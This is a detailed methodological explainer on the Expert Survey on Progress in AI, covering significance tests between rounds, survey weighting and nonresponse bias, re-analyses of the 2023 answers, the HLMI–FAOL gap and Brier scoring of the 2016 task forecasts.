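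$$T=\frac{\bar x_{2022}-\bar x_{2023}}{\sqrt{d_{2022}+d_{2023}}},\qquad d=\frac{(n-1)\,s_w^2}{h(h-1)}$$

In each round, $n$ is the number of answers and $h$ is the number left after trimming. The variance $s_w^2$ is calculated from the winsorized answers, in which the nearest remaining value replaces each trimmed one.

Grace and colleagues used a bootstrap version of the test. It first shifts both sets of answers so that their trimmed means are equal, as they would be if opinion hadn't changed. It then repeatedly draws new samples from each shifted set and calculates $T$ each time. The p-value is the share of draws in which $T$ is at least as far from zero as the $T$ calculated from the original answers.

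| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the trimmed mean (years) | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 7.6 to 17.4 | 13.1 to 62.0 |
| T | 4.96 | 2.84 |
| p-value | .0001 | .0052 |

The paper reports the p-value for HLMI as .0001 in the text and 0 in the table of results. Every p-value in that table is a multiple of 0.0002, which suggests 5,000 draws. If so, a value of 0 means that none of the draws produced a $T$ as large as 4.96. Under a normal distribution, a value that extreme would occur less than once in a million samples, so the evidence is stronger than .0001 suggests, but 5,000 draws were too few to show this.

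The same table contains 39 tests, covering HLMI, FAOL, 32 tasks and five occupations (the four named ones and the respondent's own choice of the last to be automated). Thirteen have p-values below .05, all towards earlier dates, whereas chance alone would produce about two. Dividing the threshold by 39 to correct for the number of tests lowers it to .0013, and only HLMI's p-value is below that. This correction is harsh for FAOL if one regards it as one of two main questions and the other tests as secondary, since its p-value is well below the two-test threshold of .025.

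### Why the test doesn't cover the headline year

Yuen's test shows that researchers in the fixed-probabilities half gave lower numbers in 2023. The published shift from 2060 to 2047 is a different quantity because it also includes the fixed-years half, comes from averaging probabilities instead of years, and depends on complete curves, including those of the optimists and sceptics whose answers the test trims.

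The mixture's 50% year can change even when no forecaster's stated 50% year does. If C kept her 50% year of 101 but became less certain, with a Gamma shape of 1 instead of 2, she would give more probability to the next few decades. The 50% year of the mixture of A, B and C would then fall from 28.4 to 25.5. A test based on the stated 50% years would not detect this change.

The test also compares years until arrival, not arrival dates. Someone who expected HLMI in 2050 in both rounds would have answered 28 in 2022 and 27 in 2023. A little more than one year of the 12.5-year fall therefore comes from the time between the surveys. The result for HLMI still holds, since even the lower end of the interval is 7.6 years.

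One way to test directly whether the aggregate changed between rounds is to bootstrap both rounds, subtract one 50% year from the other in each pair of draws, and see whether the interval for the difference includes zero. Zhang and colleagues instead used a randomization test, which shuffles respondents between the rounds, rebuilds both group curves, and records how far apart they are. If the real curves are no further apart than most of the shuffled ones, the difference could be due to chance.

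They measured the distance between the curves from 2019 to 2080 both as the largest vertical gap (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) and as the area between them (the Wasserstein metric). The largest gap between the 2016 respondents and the new 2019 respondents was 4.3 points (p = 0.65). For the 49 people who answered both times, it was 18.7 points, but the p-value was still 0.11. A gap that large would be overwhelming evidence of a change in a sample of ESPAI's size, but it is compatible with chance in a panel of 49, so the result doesn't show that the panel's views stayed the same.

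A rough version of this comparison is possible for 2022 and 2023 without the individual answers. The 2022 curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. A straight line between those points gives 33% in 2047, and the true figure was probably a few points higher because the real curve lies above that line. The 2023 curve is at 50% in that year. The gap is therefore between 10 and 17 points, and sampling error could explain only about 3.6. For FAOL in 2116, the same method gives a similar gap, with a sampling error of about 6 points. The aggregate forecasts for both milestones really moved, although the evidence is much stronger for HLMI. By the same standard, the change from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 rounds is far too small to distinguish from no change.

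## Survey weights and what is lost without them

The bootstrap can't detect bias in who replies. Pollsters correct for this bias with survey weights, which make some respondents count for more than others so that the sample resembles the population. ESPAI's published curves are unweighted, so every respondent counts equally, even if some kinds of researchers were more likely to reply than others.

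### The weighted mixture

If respondent $i$ has weight $w_i$, the aggregate curve becomes

$$\bar F_w(t)=\frac{\sum_i w_iF_i(t)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Analysts apply the weights only when they average the curves. The weights don't change the Gamma curve fitted to each person's answers, and equal weights give the simple average.

Suppose that researchers who expect the milestone as early as A does are half as likely to reply as researchers like B and C. A then stands for twice as many people and gets a weight of 2, while B and C keep a weight of 1. At year 30 the weighted average is

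$$\frac{2\times96.0\%+49.6\%+9.0\%}{4}\approx62.6\%$$

compared with 51.5% without weights. The 50% year moves from 28.4 to 19.4.

Such weights are inverse-probability weights, $w_i=1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the probability that person $i$ is in the sample. That probability is the chance of being invited multiplied by the chance of replying if invited. The organisers control the first factor, which was practically the same for everyone within each of the 2022 and 2023 rounds, but they have to estimate the second from data on who replied.

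Post-stratification requires only group sizes. If a group makes up a share $P_g$ of the population and $R_g$ of the respondents, each of its members gets the weight $P_g/R_g$. For example, if 30% of authors work in industry but only 20% of respondents do, each industry respondent gets a weight of 1.5. Analysts who want to match several characteristics at once often use raking. They adjust the weights to match the population by region, then adjust them again to match it by seniority. The second adjustment makes the regional match slightly less exact, so they repeat both steps until the weights fit both characteristics.

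Unequal weights make the average less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the loss as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For weights of 2, 1 and 1, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $16/6\approx2.7$, so the three respondents give about as much precision as 2.7 equally weighted ones. Replacing $n$ with $n_{\text{eff}}$ in the formula for the half-width of the confidence band gives only an approximate weighted version, because Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the forecasts.

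### Why the published curves have no weights

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and the 2023 preprint by Grace and colleagues never mention survey weights. Zhang and colleagues describe no weighting step in their aggregation or bootstrap. All three teams compared respondents with nonrespondents and concluded that any bias was unlikely to be large. That may be why they saw no need for weights, but none of them says so.

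The method allows survey weights. Several practical obstacles could prevent their use with a survey like this, but most have a remedy.

The most basic obstacle is a lack of information about the people who didn't reply, though ESPAI had some. The team collected public information on 399 randomly chosen nonrespondents for 2016 and 589 for 2023. A random sample is enough to estimate the share of nonrespondents in each group. If 25% of the 589 worked in industry, the standard error would be 1.8 percentage points. The team would also need the same information about respondents. In 2023 it collected this for only 369 of the 2,778, so for the other 2,409 it would have to search further or rely on the survey's own demographic questions.

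This problem is harder for outside analysts because the team anonymized the 2023 responses before publishing them. Outsiders can't look up a respondent's employer or citation count, so they can weight only by characteristics that the file contains.

Weighting is also difficult when groups are small. Some tasks received 24 answers in 2016. Dividing those answers by three regions and two framings would leave about four people in each of six cells, and one unusual forecast could dominate a cell. Analysts can merge categories or rake on one characteristic at a time, but both methods lose some of the correction.

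If a program doesn't accept weights, an analyst can still get the correct weighted curve by entering A's curve twice. But an ordinary bootstrap would then treat the four rows as four independent people, although their effective number is only 2.7, and the band would be too narrow. The median-parameter method requires weighted medians, which are values with half of the total weight on either side.

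An analyst who bootstraps a weighted survey has to recalculate the weights in every draw, because a resample with few industry researchers should give each of them a larger weight. With fixed weights, the balance between groups would vary from draw to draw, although post-stratification is supposed to hold it constant. If the population shares come from a sample of nonrespondents, the analyst should resample those people too. Simple resampling also understates the variance in small cells, and in a cell of two people it gives only half the correct variance on average. *Resampling Inference With Complex Survey Data* (J. N. K. Rao and C. F. J. Wu, 1988) shows how to rescale the resampled data to correct such errors. These complications affect the band but not the weighted curve.

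### A survey that did use weights

A recent survey on how AI will affect the US economy reweighted the responses of its 69 economists. Its organisers used an AI agent and human assistants to look up public information about participants and nonparticipants. They found that 57% of the economists on their sampling list had more than twenty years of experience, but only 26% of participants did. North America accounted for 55% of the list and 35% of the participants.

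The organisers raked on experience and continent, merging Asia with the smaller regions. They left out citations, age and publications in leading journals because the sample was too small to support many variables. The largest weight was 13 times the smallest. Matching experience alone would reduce the effective sample size from 69 to about 46, and matching continent as well would reduce it to about 39 if the two characteristics were unrelated.

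The weights left the median forecast for economic growth around 2050 at 2.5% a year, but lowered the forecast that assumed rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5%, making it less dramatic. Under the same assumption, they lowered the forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 from 58% to 55%, making it more dramatic. It would have been hard to guess the direction of the correction in advance.

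ESPAI has much larger samples for its main questions, so it could afford weights more easily.

### Who replies

The response rate in the ESPAI series has fallen with every round, from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. Grace and colleagues argue that the 15% rate in 2023 is normal for a large expert survey. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

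A low response rate doesn't by itself bias the forecast. If a share $r$ of the people invited reply, the bias at year $t$ is

$$\bar F_R(t)-\bar F_{\text{pop}}(t)=(1-r)\bigl(\bar F_R(t)-\bar F_N(t)\bigr)$$

where $\bar F_R$ is the respondents' average curve, $\bar F_N$ is the average curve the nonrespondents would have given, and $\bar F_{\text{pop}}$ is the average over everyone invited. The bias is zero if the two groups would have given the same average. A characteristic such as seniority therefore biases the result only if it is related both to replying and to the forecast.

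In 2016, the characteristics related to whether people replied were mostly not the ones related to their forecasts. Nonrespondents had on average 65% more citations than respondents and 11.1 years in the field instead of 8.6. Women made up 10.0% of nonrespondents and 5.4% of respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* calls these differences small, although they are statistically significant. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when people expected HLMI. The region where respondents had been undergraduates did predict this, but the regional shares of respondents and nonrespondents were similar enough for chance to explain the differences.

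Zhang and colleagues had a response rate of 20%. They found that respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and is cited) and were more likely to work in academia than nonrespondents, but saw no "concerning levels of response bias". However, their HLMI curve includes only 289 of the 2,652 people they contacted, or 11%, mainly because many who opened the survey didn't answer the forecasting questions.

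Such gaps were rare in ESPAI's 2023 round, where on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, leaving aside demographic, free-text and conditional questions. Whether people took the survey at all mattered more. Grace and colleagues compared the response rates of several groups with the overall rate. The last two columns convert their figures into approximate response rates and into the weight each group would get if analysts corrected for that characteristic alone:

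| Group | Likelihood of replying, relative to the overall rate | Approximate response rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in industry | 61% | 9% | 1.64 |
| Women | 66% | 10% | 1.52 |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | 10% | 1.45 |
| In Asia | 84% | 13% | 1.19 |

The team checked whether these characteristics were related to forecasts of HLMI and found that most had little influence. Region was again the exception.

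The low response from industry may have continued, and the 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced models. Survey weights could restore their share of the population, but that share may be small. Suppose these researchers make up 5% of authors and 2% of respondents, and give HLMI an 80% chance by a date for which everyone else says 50%. Correcting their share would raise the average by only 0.9 percentage points. Someone who thinks these researchers know more than others about what is coming would want to count them for more than their share, but that is a judgement about expertise, and survey weights only make a sample representative.

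People who care about the future of AI may also be more likely to take a survey about it. To limit this, the 2016 invitation didn't mention the survey's content, and the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". But the 2023 emails linked to past rounds, which had received a lot of publicity. Grace and colleagues report that only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 7.6% about when HLMI would arrive. They conclude that the issue isn't ideological for most respondents.

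This evidence is weaker than it looks. According to a table in the same preprint, 1,113 respondents (about 40% of the sample) had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for nonrespondents, because public records don't include it. Weights can't correct for a characteristic observed only among respondents unless analysts know its share in the population from another source.

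### Regional differences

In 2016, the aggregate curve for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia reached 50% for HLMI after 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. In a regression that also accounted for gender, citations, seniority and question framing, the time until respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance was about 2.9 times as long for the North American group as for the Asian group, and about 1.7 times as long for the European group.

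The gap between Asian and North American forecasts varied by milestone. It was less than half a year for truck drivers, but for the automation of all jobs, Asian respondents forecast 104 years and North Americans 169. Europeans expected AI researchers to be automatable after 80 years, earlier than respondents from Asia (109) or North America (124). Respondents from a region therefore aren't uniformly optimistic or pessimistic, and a weight that barely affects one milestone can matter for another.

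Zhang and colleagues also found earlier forecasts among people who had studied in Asia. They describe these forecasts as 49% shorter than North Americans', but that figure treats a log-scale coefficient as a percentage. The coefficients in their table, $-0.47$ and $-0.50$, correspond to reductions of 38% and 39%. They warn that none of the significant results in these regressions would remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

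In 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents. This isn't directly comparable with the 44-year gap in 2016, which left out Europeans, whose forecasts fell in between. With an 11-year gap, a change in the mix of respondents can shift the combined forecast from one round to the next. If the share from Asia rose by ten percentage points, the 50% year would come about one year earlier. Weighting every round to the same regional shares would remove this effect.

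The small panel of people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 shows how such an imbalance can arise. Only 14% of those who replied again had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. This may be one reason why the panel's 2016 answers gave a 50% year of 2062, while the same method gives 2058 for the whole 2016 sample. Weights could restore the balance, but only about seven of the panel's 49 members had studied in Asia, and each would have to count as nearly two people.

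### What weights would have changed

The 2016 figures are detailed enough for a rough post-stratification by region. Since 21% of those invited replied, each region's share of everyone invited is about 21% of its share among respondents plus 79% of its share among nonrespondents.

| Undergraduate region | Respondents | Nonrespondents | Everyone invited | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 33.5% | 1.10 |
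| Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% | 24.3% | 0.90 |
| North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 22.8% | 0.90 |
| Middle East and other | 8.6% | 7.6% | 7.8% | 0.91 |
| Unknown | 8.4% | 12.5% | 11.6% | 1.39 |

Weighting by region would move three percentage points of the total weight to Asia. Even if the Asian curve were 30 points above the others at the published 50% year, the aggregate would rise by about 0.9 points, much less than the 4.3-point sampling error estimated for that round. The effective sample size would fall from 259 to about 253. Both effects are small, despite the 44-year gap, because Asians were almost as likely to reply as everyone else.

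The same is probably true of 2023. Suppose that 40% of the authors were in Asia. At 84% of the overall response rate, they would make up 33.6% of respondents, 6.4 points below their actual share. If their forecasts were 11 years earlier than the others', weighting would move the 50% year earlier by about $0.064\times11=0.7$ years. This calculation treats being in Asia and having studied there as the same thing, although many researchers who studied in Asia now work elsewhere.

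There is no published estimate of how HLMI forecasts differ between industry researchers and others. If industry researchers made up 25% of the authors, they would be about 15% of respondents. A difference of ten percentage points between their average probability and everyone else's would bias the aggregate by about one point.

Whether such a correction is worthwhile depends on how much precision it costs. If weights remove the bias completely, they reduce the expected squared error whenever

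$$\text{bias}^2>\left(\frac{n}{n_{\text{eff}}}-1\right)\frac{s^2}{n}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual probabilities. The industry weights would reduce the effective sample size for HLMI from 1,714 to about 1,600. With $s=0.35$, as in the earlier calculations, they would be worth using for any bias larger than about a quarter of a percentage point. In a panel of 49 people, weights that halved the effective sample size would raise the standard error from 5 to 7 points, so the bias would have to exceed 5 points. Large samples therefore have more to gain from weights. Their sampling error is already small, so bias accounts for more of the total error.

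Correcting for many characteristics at once would add more noise to the estimate. If the effects in the 2023 table multiply, a highly cited woman who works in industry in Asia is 23% as likely to reply as the average author and should get a weight of 4.3. There can't be many such respondents, so a few of them would represent a whole group. Analysts often cap weights, at 3 for example, which adds a little bias but makes the result more stable.

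All these corrections assume that, within each group, the people who replied resemble those who didn't. If enthusiasts are more likely to reply in every region and every kind of job, weighting by region and job leaves that bias in place.

### Checks that don't need weights

The simplest substitute for survey weights is a separate curve for each group. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* shows these by region, country, seniority and citations. Readers who think the sample underrepresents a group can combine the curves in different proportions. This works for one characteristic at a time, but not for combinations such as industry researchers in Asia.

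Comparing the old and new conference venues tests whether the choice of population matters. Authors at the two sets of venues held similar opinions in 2023. For 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a survey by Toby Walsh, who asked a broader group a nearly identical question. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among Walsh's AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists, compared with 2057 among the machine-learning researchers. Agreement between such groups suggests that the choice of whom to invite didn't determine the result, but it provides little evidence about the views of invitees who didn't respond.

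Late respondents can offer a hint about the people who never answered. Someone who answers only after the fourth reminder almost didn't answer, and may resemble those who didn't. The main 2023 survey ran from 15 to 24 October and included reminders on four days, so Grace and colleagues could compare early and late answers, but they don't report such a comparison.

It would also be hard to interpret. Suppose the first third of respondents gave HLMI an average probability of 52% by some date, the second third 50% and the last third 48%. With a 15% response rate, each third represents 5% of the people invited. If the trend continued in a straight line through the other 85%, their average would be about 30% and the average for everyone invited would be about 33%. Few people would trust an extrapolation that far beyond the data, but if the trend were real it would be a reason for concern.

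The 2023 survey also tested whether payment affected willingness to reply. The team first offered $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. If less interested people, who reply only when paid, expected HLMI at a different time, the two groups' forecasts from before the extension should differ. The preprint doesn't compare them. With about 1,000 people invited to each group, a comparison could detect only a large difference, probably ten points or more.

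### The worst case

Without any assumption about the nonrespondents, the survey says very little about the population. If 15% reply and give HLMI an average probability of 50% by some date, the average over everyone invited is

$$0.15\times50\%+0.85\times\bar F_N$$

The nonrespondents' average $\bar F_N$ could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the population average could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. The lowest possible curve never rises above 15% and the highest starts at 85%, so the answers alone set no limit on the year in which the population average reaches 50%.

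| Round | Response rate | Possible population average if respondents give 50% | Bias if nonrespondents differ by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 10.5% to 89.5% | 7.9 points |
| 2022 | 17% | 8.5% to 91.5% | 8.3 points |
| 2023 | 15% | 7.5% to 92.5% | 8.5 points |
| 2024 | 10% | 5% to 95% | 9.0 points |

The 2023 range would be slightly wider if it covered all authors at the six venues. The team collected about 21,800 names but had working addresses for only 18,459, so the 2,778 respondents are 12.7% of all authors.

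These extremes would occur only if every nonrespondent were certain of the same answer, which is implausible. A sensitivity analysis uses milder assumptions. If the nonrespondents' average is within 10 points of the respondents', the 2023 population average is between 41.5% and 58.5%. The curve probably rises by one to two points a year near the published 50% year, so that year could be off by roughly four to nine years in either direction. A difference of two points between respondents and nonrespondents would cause a bias of 1.7 points, as large as the half-width of the sampling band for HLMI.

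The known differences between groups suggest another limit on the population average. Suppose the most optimistic region gives 60% and the most pessimistic 45%. If the nonrespondents' average lies between those figures, the population average is between about 46% and 59%. If people who expect HLMI soon are also keener to answer, the true average is at most 50%. But it isn't clear that they are, because the low response from industry and from Asia could work in the opposite direction.

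Comparisons between rounds need a weaker assumption, because a constant bias cancels out. The fall in the response rate from 17% in 2022 to 10% in 2024 matters little here. If nonrespondents always differed from respondents by 10 points, it would change the bias by only 0.7 points. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the probability of HLMI by 2047 rose by 10 to 17 points. For selection to explain the whole rise, the difference between respondents and nonrespondents would have had to change by 12 to 20 points in little more than a year. That seems unlikely, though selection could explain part of the rise.

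## Re-analyses of the survey data and checks against events

AI Impacts publishes the anonymized answers, so anyone can repeat the analysis with different choices. In December 2024, Adamczewski did so for the 2023 round and got 2073 as the year by which the probability reaches 50%. The original analysis of the same answers had given 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL).

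### Four changes to the 2023 analysis

Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast. He took the median of the individual probabilities at each date instead of the mean, and replaced the Gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer. He also drew a band showing disagreement between respondents instead of sampling error.

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
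|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, otherwise original method (estimate) | about 2036 | 2070s | well after 2110 |
| Both questions, median, flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first, second and fourth rows are Adamczewski's figures. His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL instead of the published 2116, and he doesn't explain the difference. The third row is a rough estimate that averages the first two curves, using straight lines between their known points. This row helps separate the effects of the changes.

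Pooling the questions moves the 50% year for HLMI by about 25 years, and switching to the median then makes little difference.

Using the median makes much more difference at the two ends of the curve, where it delays the 20% year by roughly twelve years and brings the 80% year forward by even more. The two original curves are at 80% and 50% in 2110, an average of 65%, but the median curve reaches 80% in 2103. The flexible curves can't explain this, since Adamczewski found that they hardly change the aggregate.

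He also reports very high confidence that the new band is an improvement, high confidence in the flexible curves, moderate confidence in pooling the questions and very low confidence in the median. He considers the mean reasonable too, and chose the median only because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years. The fairly narrow range from 2048 to 2103 therefore depends mainly on using the median, the change he is least confident in.

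The new band leaves the forecast unchanged. It covers the middle half of the individual curves, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. In 2048 it spans probabilities from 1% to 60%, and in 2103 from 25% to 100%. A band that contained 95% of the curves would cover almost the entire chart.

Part of this spread comes from wording, because the pool contains answers to two questions, each asked in two framings. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided, but his band shows how far the experts disagree, which is what most readers want to know when they see a shaded area.

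### How to put the result into words

Adamczewski advises against quoting only the year by which full automation is 50% likely. He suggests saying that the median expert thinks it is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, and then giving the range for the middle half of experts. He admits that this is still a simplification, since nobody answered a question about 2048 or 2103.

Reporting two points on the curve is better than reporting one, because two points show that the forecast covers many decades. But his shortest version, that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, goes too far. It omits that the range has only a 60% probability and that experts disagree about it. A quarter of the individual curves are still below 25% in 2103.

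Ben Weinstein-Raun announced the re-analysis in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. He welcomed the new charts and the open code, which lets anyone run their own version, and recommended the report to people who elicit or present expert estimates. He was a lead author on the 2023 survey paper, so his praise shows that someone on the original team took the criticism well, but it isn't an outside check.

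The comments on a LessWrong post about Adamczewski's report are about a $10,000 bet that the poster had added, on whether superintelligent AI would arrive by the end of 2028, so they don't provide an outside check either. One reader objected that such a system might exist in 2027 but go unrecognized until 2030, in which case the wrong side would win. Anyone scoring the survey's forecasts faces the same difficulty.

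### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

Pooling the two questions has such a large effect because the answers to them are so far apart. The gap has appeared in every round:

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | Years ahead (HLMI, FAOL) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 45, 120 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 38, 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 24, 93 | 3.9 |
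| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 18, 74 | 4.1 |

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates has narrowed since 2022, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present. In relative terms it has grown, with FAOL 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in the 2016 forecast and 4.1 times as far away in the 2024 forecast.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting didn't create it. In 2023, half the respondents to each question gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, including 20. At 20 years, the average probability was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL, and the medians were 30% and 2%. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached fixed levels. Their median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. The respondents to each question were selected at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have held very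 different views beforehand.

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts without choosing between them. If respondents understood HLMI and FAOL as the same event, the gap is a framing effect. But they may have seen tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. The gap could also arise because only the HLMI question assumes that science continues undisrupted, or because respondents answer questions about particular jobs before the FAOL question. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 round still don't know why the gap is so large.

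The assumption that science continues without major disruption probably explains little of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. In 2047 the HLMI curve is at 50% and the FAOL curve is a little below 20%. Suppose respondents thought the two milestones would arrive together unless a disruption delayed them beyond 2047. They would have to put the chance of such a disruption at 60% to lower 50% to 20%. Some researchers may be that worried about war or a ban on research, but 60% seems far too high for an average.

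The earlier questions are a more plausible cause, although nobody has tested this. Just before the FAOL question, respondents have to think of an occupation that will be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a job that is hard to automate may give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". AI Impacts could test this by asking a random group of HLMI respondents to name the hardest task before they give a date.

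Respondents may also find it hard to ignore customers, laws and professional bodies when they think about occupations, even though both questions include an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. If so, the HLMI answers are closer than the occupation answers to a forecast of what machines will be able to do.

The 2023 survey also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extrapolating their answers at a constant pace gives another indication of when they expect human-level AI. If a researcher has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has covered a third of the distance in that time, it would need another twenty years. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL.

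This supports the earlier date only weakly. HLMI requires every area to reach human level, so its date depends on the slowest area, while the median describes a typical one. On the other hand, the projection assumes that progress continues at a constant speed, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

### Should the two questions be pooled?

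Adamczewski's main argument for pooling is that the two definitions are so similar that respondents should in principle give the same forecast for both. ESPAI's analysts already average the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers for the same reason. He argues that anyone who refuses to combine different wordings should also publish those two sets of answers separately.

He also argues that readers will remember a single date whatever the analysts do, and that publishing two lets them choose the one they prefer. To see which they choose, he looked at 20 articles that cite the 2024 preprint of the survey's results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Seven articles are a small sample, but the result matches how the press usually reports the survey's findings.

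The first argument against pooling is that the HLMI and FAOL answers are inconsistent. If machines can do every task (HLMI), they can do every occupation (FAOL), so a consistent group should give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI at every date, apart from the effect of the assumption about science. The 2023 answers break this rule by a wide margin, so at least one of the questions must give a misleading picture of what researchers believe. Averaging the two keeps about half of the error and hides the inconsistency.

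The pooled date also depends on how the two questions are weighted. More people answered the HLMI question (1,714) than the FAOL question (774), so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to make both questions count equally. If each answer had counted once, HLMI would have had 69% of the weight, and the pooled 50% year under the original averaging method would have fallen in the 2060s instead of the 2070s. Equal weighting is the obvious choice for someone who doesn't know which question is better, but nothing in the data supports it.

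It seems best to publish the two forecasts side by side and add the pooled one for readers who need a single number. Quoting only the pooled date of 2073 avoids favouring one question, but that date is decades away from the result of either.

### Which choices move the date most

The table ranks the main sources of variation by their effect on the 50% year. The last column shows whether both sides of a comparison use the same answers. Where they don't, random assignment still makes the groups comparable.

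| Source of variation | Comparison | Difference | Same answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | HLMI and FAOL, 2023 | 69 years | No, random groups in one survey |
| Framing | Fixed probabilities and fixed years, HLMI, 2023 | 17 years | No, random halves of one survey |
| Pooling rule | Mixture and median parameters, HLMI, 2016 | 3 years | Yes |
| Sampling error | 95% interval, HLMI, 2023 | 1 to 2 years either way | Yes, resampled |
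| Curve family | Gamma and straight lines, fixed-years half, HLMI, 2023 | about 1 year | Yes |

The two largest effects come from the questionnaire. The three choices that analysts usually discuss at length each shift the forecast by only a few years, and the order of the last two could easily be reversed. The confidence band, the only uncertainty shown in the published charts, covers one of the smallest effects in the table.

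The framing effect also appears in questions other than HLMI. In 2023, the median respondent in the fixed-years half gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the other half, about 85% of respondents put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier.

The ranking applies to the 50% year of HLMI and would be different for other estimates. With his own settings, Adamczewski gets 50% years very similar to the original ones when he analyzes the two questions separately, but the pooling rule changes the ends of the curve considerably. The table also leaves out rules that fail on these data, such as averaging the years.

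Sampling error and the choice of curve family both affect the FAOL estimate more than the HLMI estimate. Adamczewski's rerun used the same method as the published analysis, but its FAOL date differed by six years, and the difference is unexplained.

### Scoring a forecast before every milestone has arrived

None of these comparisons shows which date is closest to the truth. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents disagree so much that only a few can be nearly right, although an average of many noisy guesses can still be accurate. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. The only way to find out how rough they are is to compare them with events, which for now is possible only for the narrow tasks.

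The Brier score makes this possible even when many tasks remain undone. The analyst picks a date $T$ and compares each forecast for that date with what had happened by then:

$$B(T)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(F_j(T)-y_j(T)\bigr)^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of milestones, $F_j(T)$ is the forecast probability that milestone $j$ arrives by $T$, and $y_j(T)$ is 1 if it has arrived and 0 if it hasn't. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the milestone has arrived and 0.09 if it hasn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

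A milestone that hasn't arrived by date $T$ counts as a 0, not as missing data, because the forecast gave a probability for that date and the outcome is known. Leaving such milestones out would seriously bias the results. If an analyst looked only at tasks completed within six years, every forecast of ten years would appear too late.

The score at one date does not measure the accuracy of the rest of the curve. Two people who gave 10% by 2023 get the same score in 2023, even if only one of them gave 90% by 2030.

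### The 2016 task forecasts

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Patrick Levermore, 2023) applied this method to 32 narrow tasks. It scored the median years that respondents had given for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each task becoming feasible, rather than ESPAI's averaged Gamma curves. It used answers only from the fixed-probabilities half, because in February 2023 none of the dates in the fixed-years questions had arrived.

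In the survey, a task counts as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to try. Levermore wrote six and a half years after the survey, so he treated anything that AI had publicly achieved by then as feasible a year earlier, five and a half years after the survey. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been feasible by that point, with a 90% interval from 7 to 15. The experts had expected about 9, by his reading of their forecasts.

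To calculate the score, he rounded each forecast down to the highest probability whose year had passed, with 10% as the minimum. This gave 24 tasks a forecast of 10%, and six of them (25%) had been achieved. Seven had a forecast of 50%, and three of those had been achieved. The only task at 90%, winning the World Series of Poker, had also been achieved. The Brier score was 0.21.

Levermore also tested whether earlier or later forecasts would have scored better. Making every forecast 1.5 times later worsened the score to 0.26, and making every one 1.5 times sooner worsened it to 0.29. Recalculating both scores from the medians in his table gives smaller increases, to 0.24 and 0.25, but the original forecasts still score best. He concluded that the experts had done fairly well and that readers should trust their other forecasts slightly more.

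The experts were good at predicting how many tasks AI would master, but much worse at predicting which ones. If one interpolates linearly between the stated years instead of rounding down, the forecasts imply 9.2 completed tasks out of 32, an average probability of 29% per task, and score 0.22. A forecast of 29% for every task would have scored the same.

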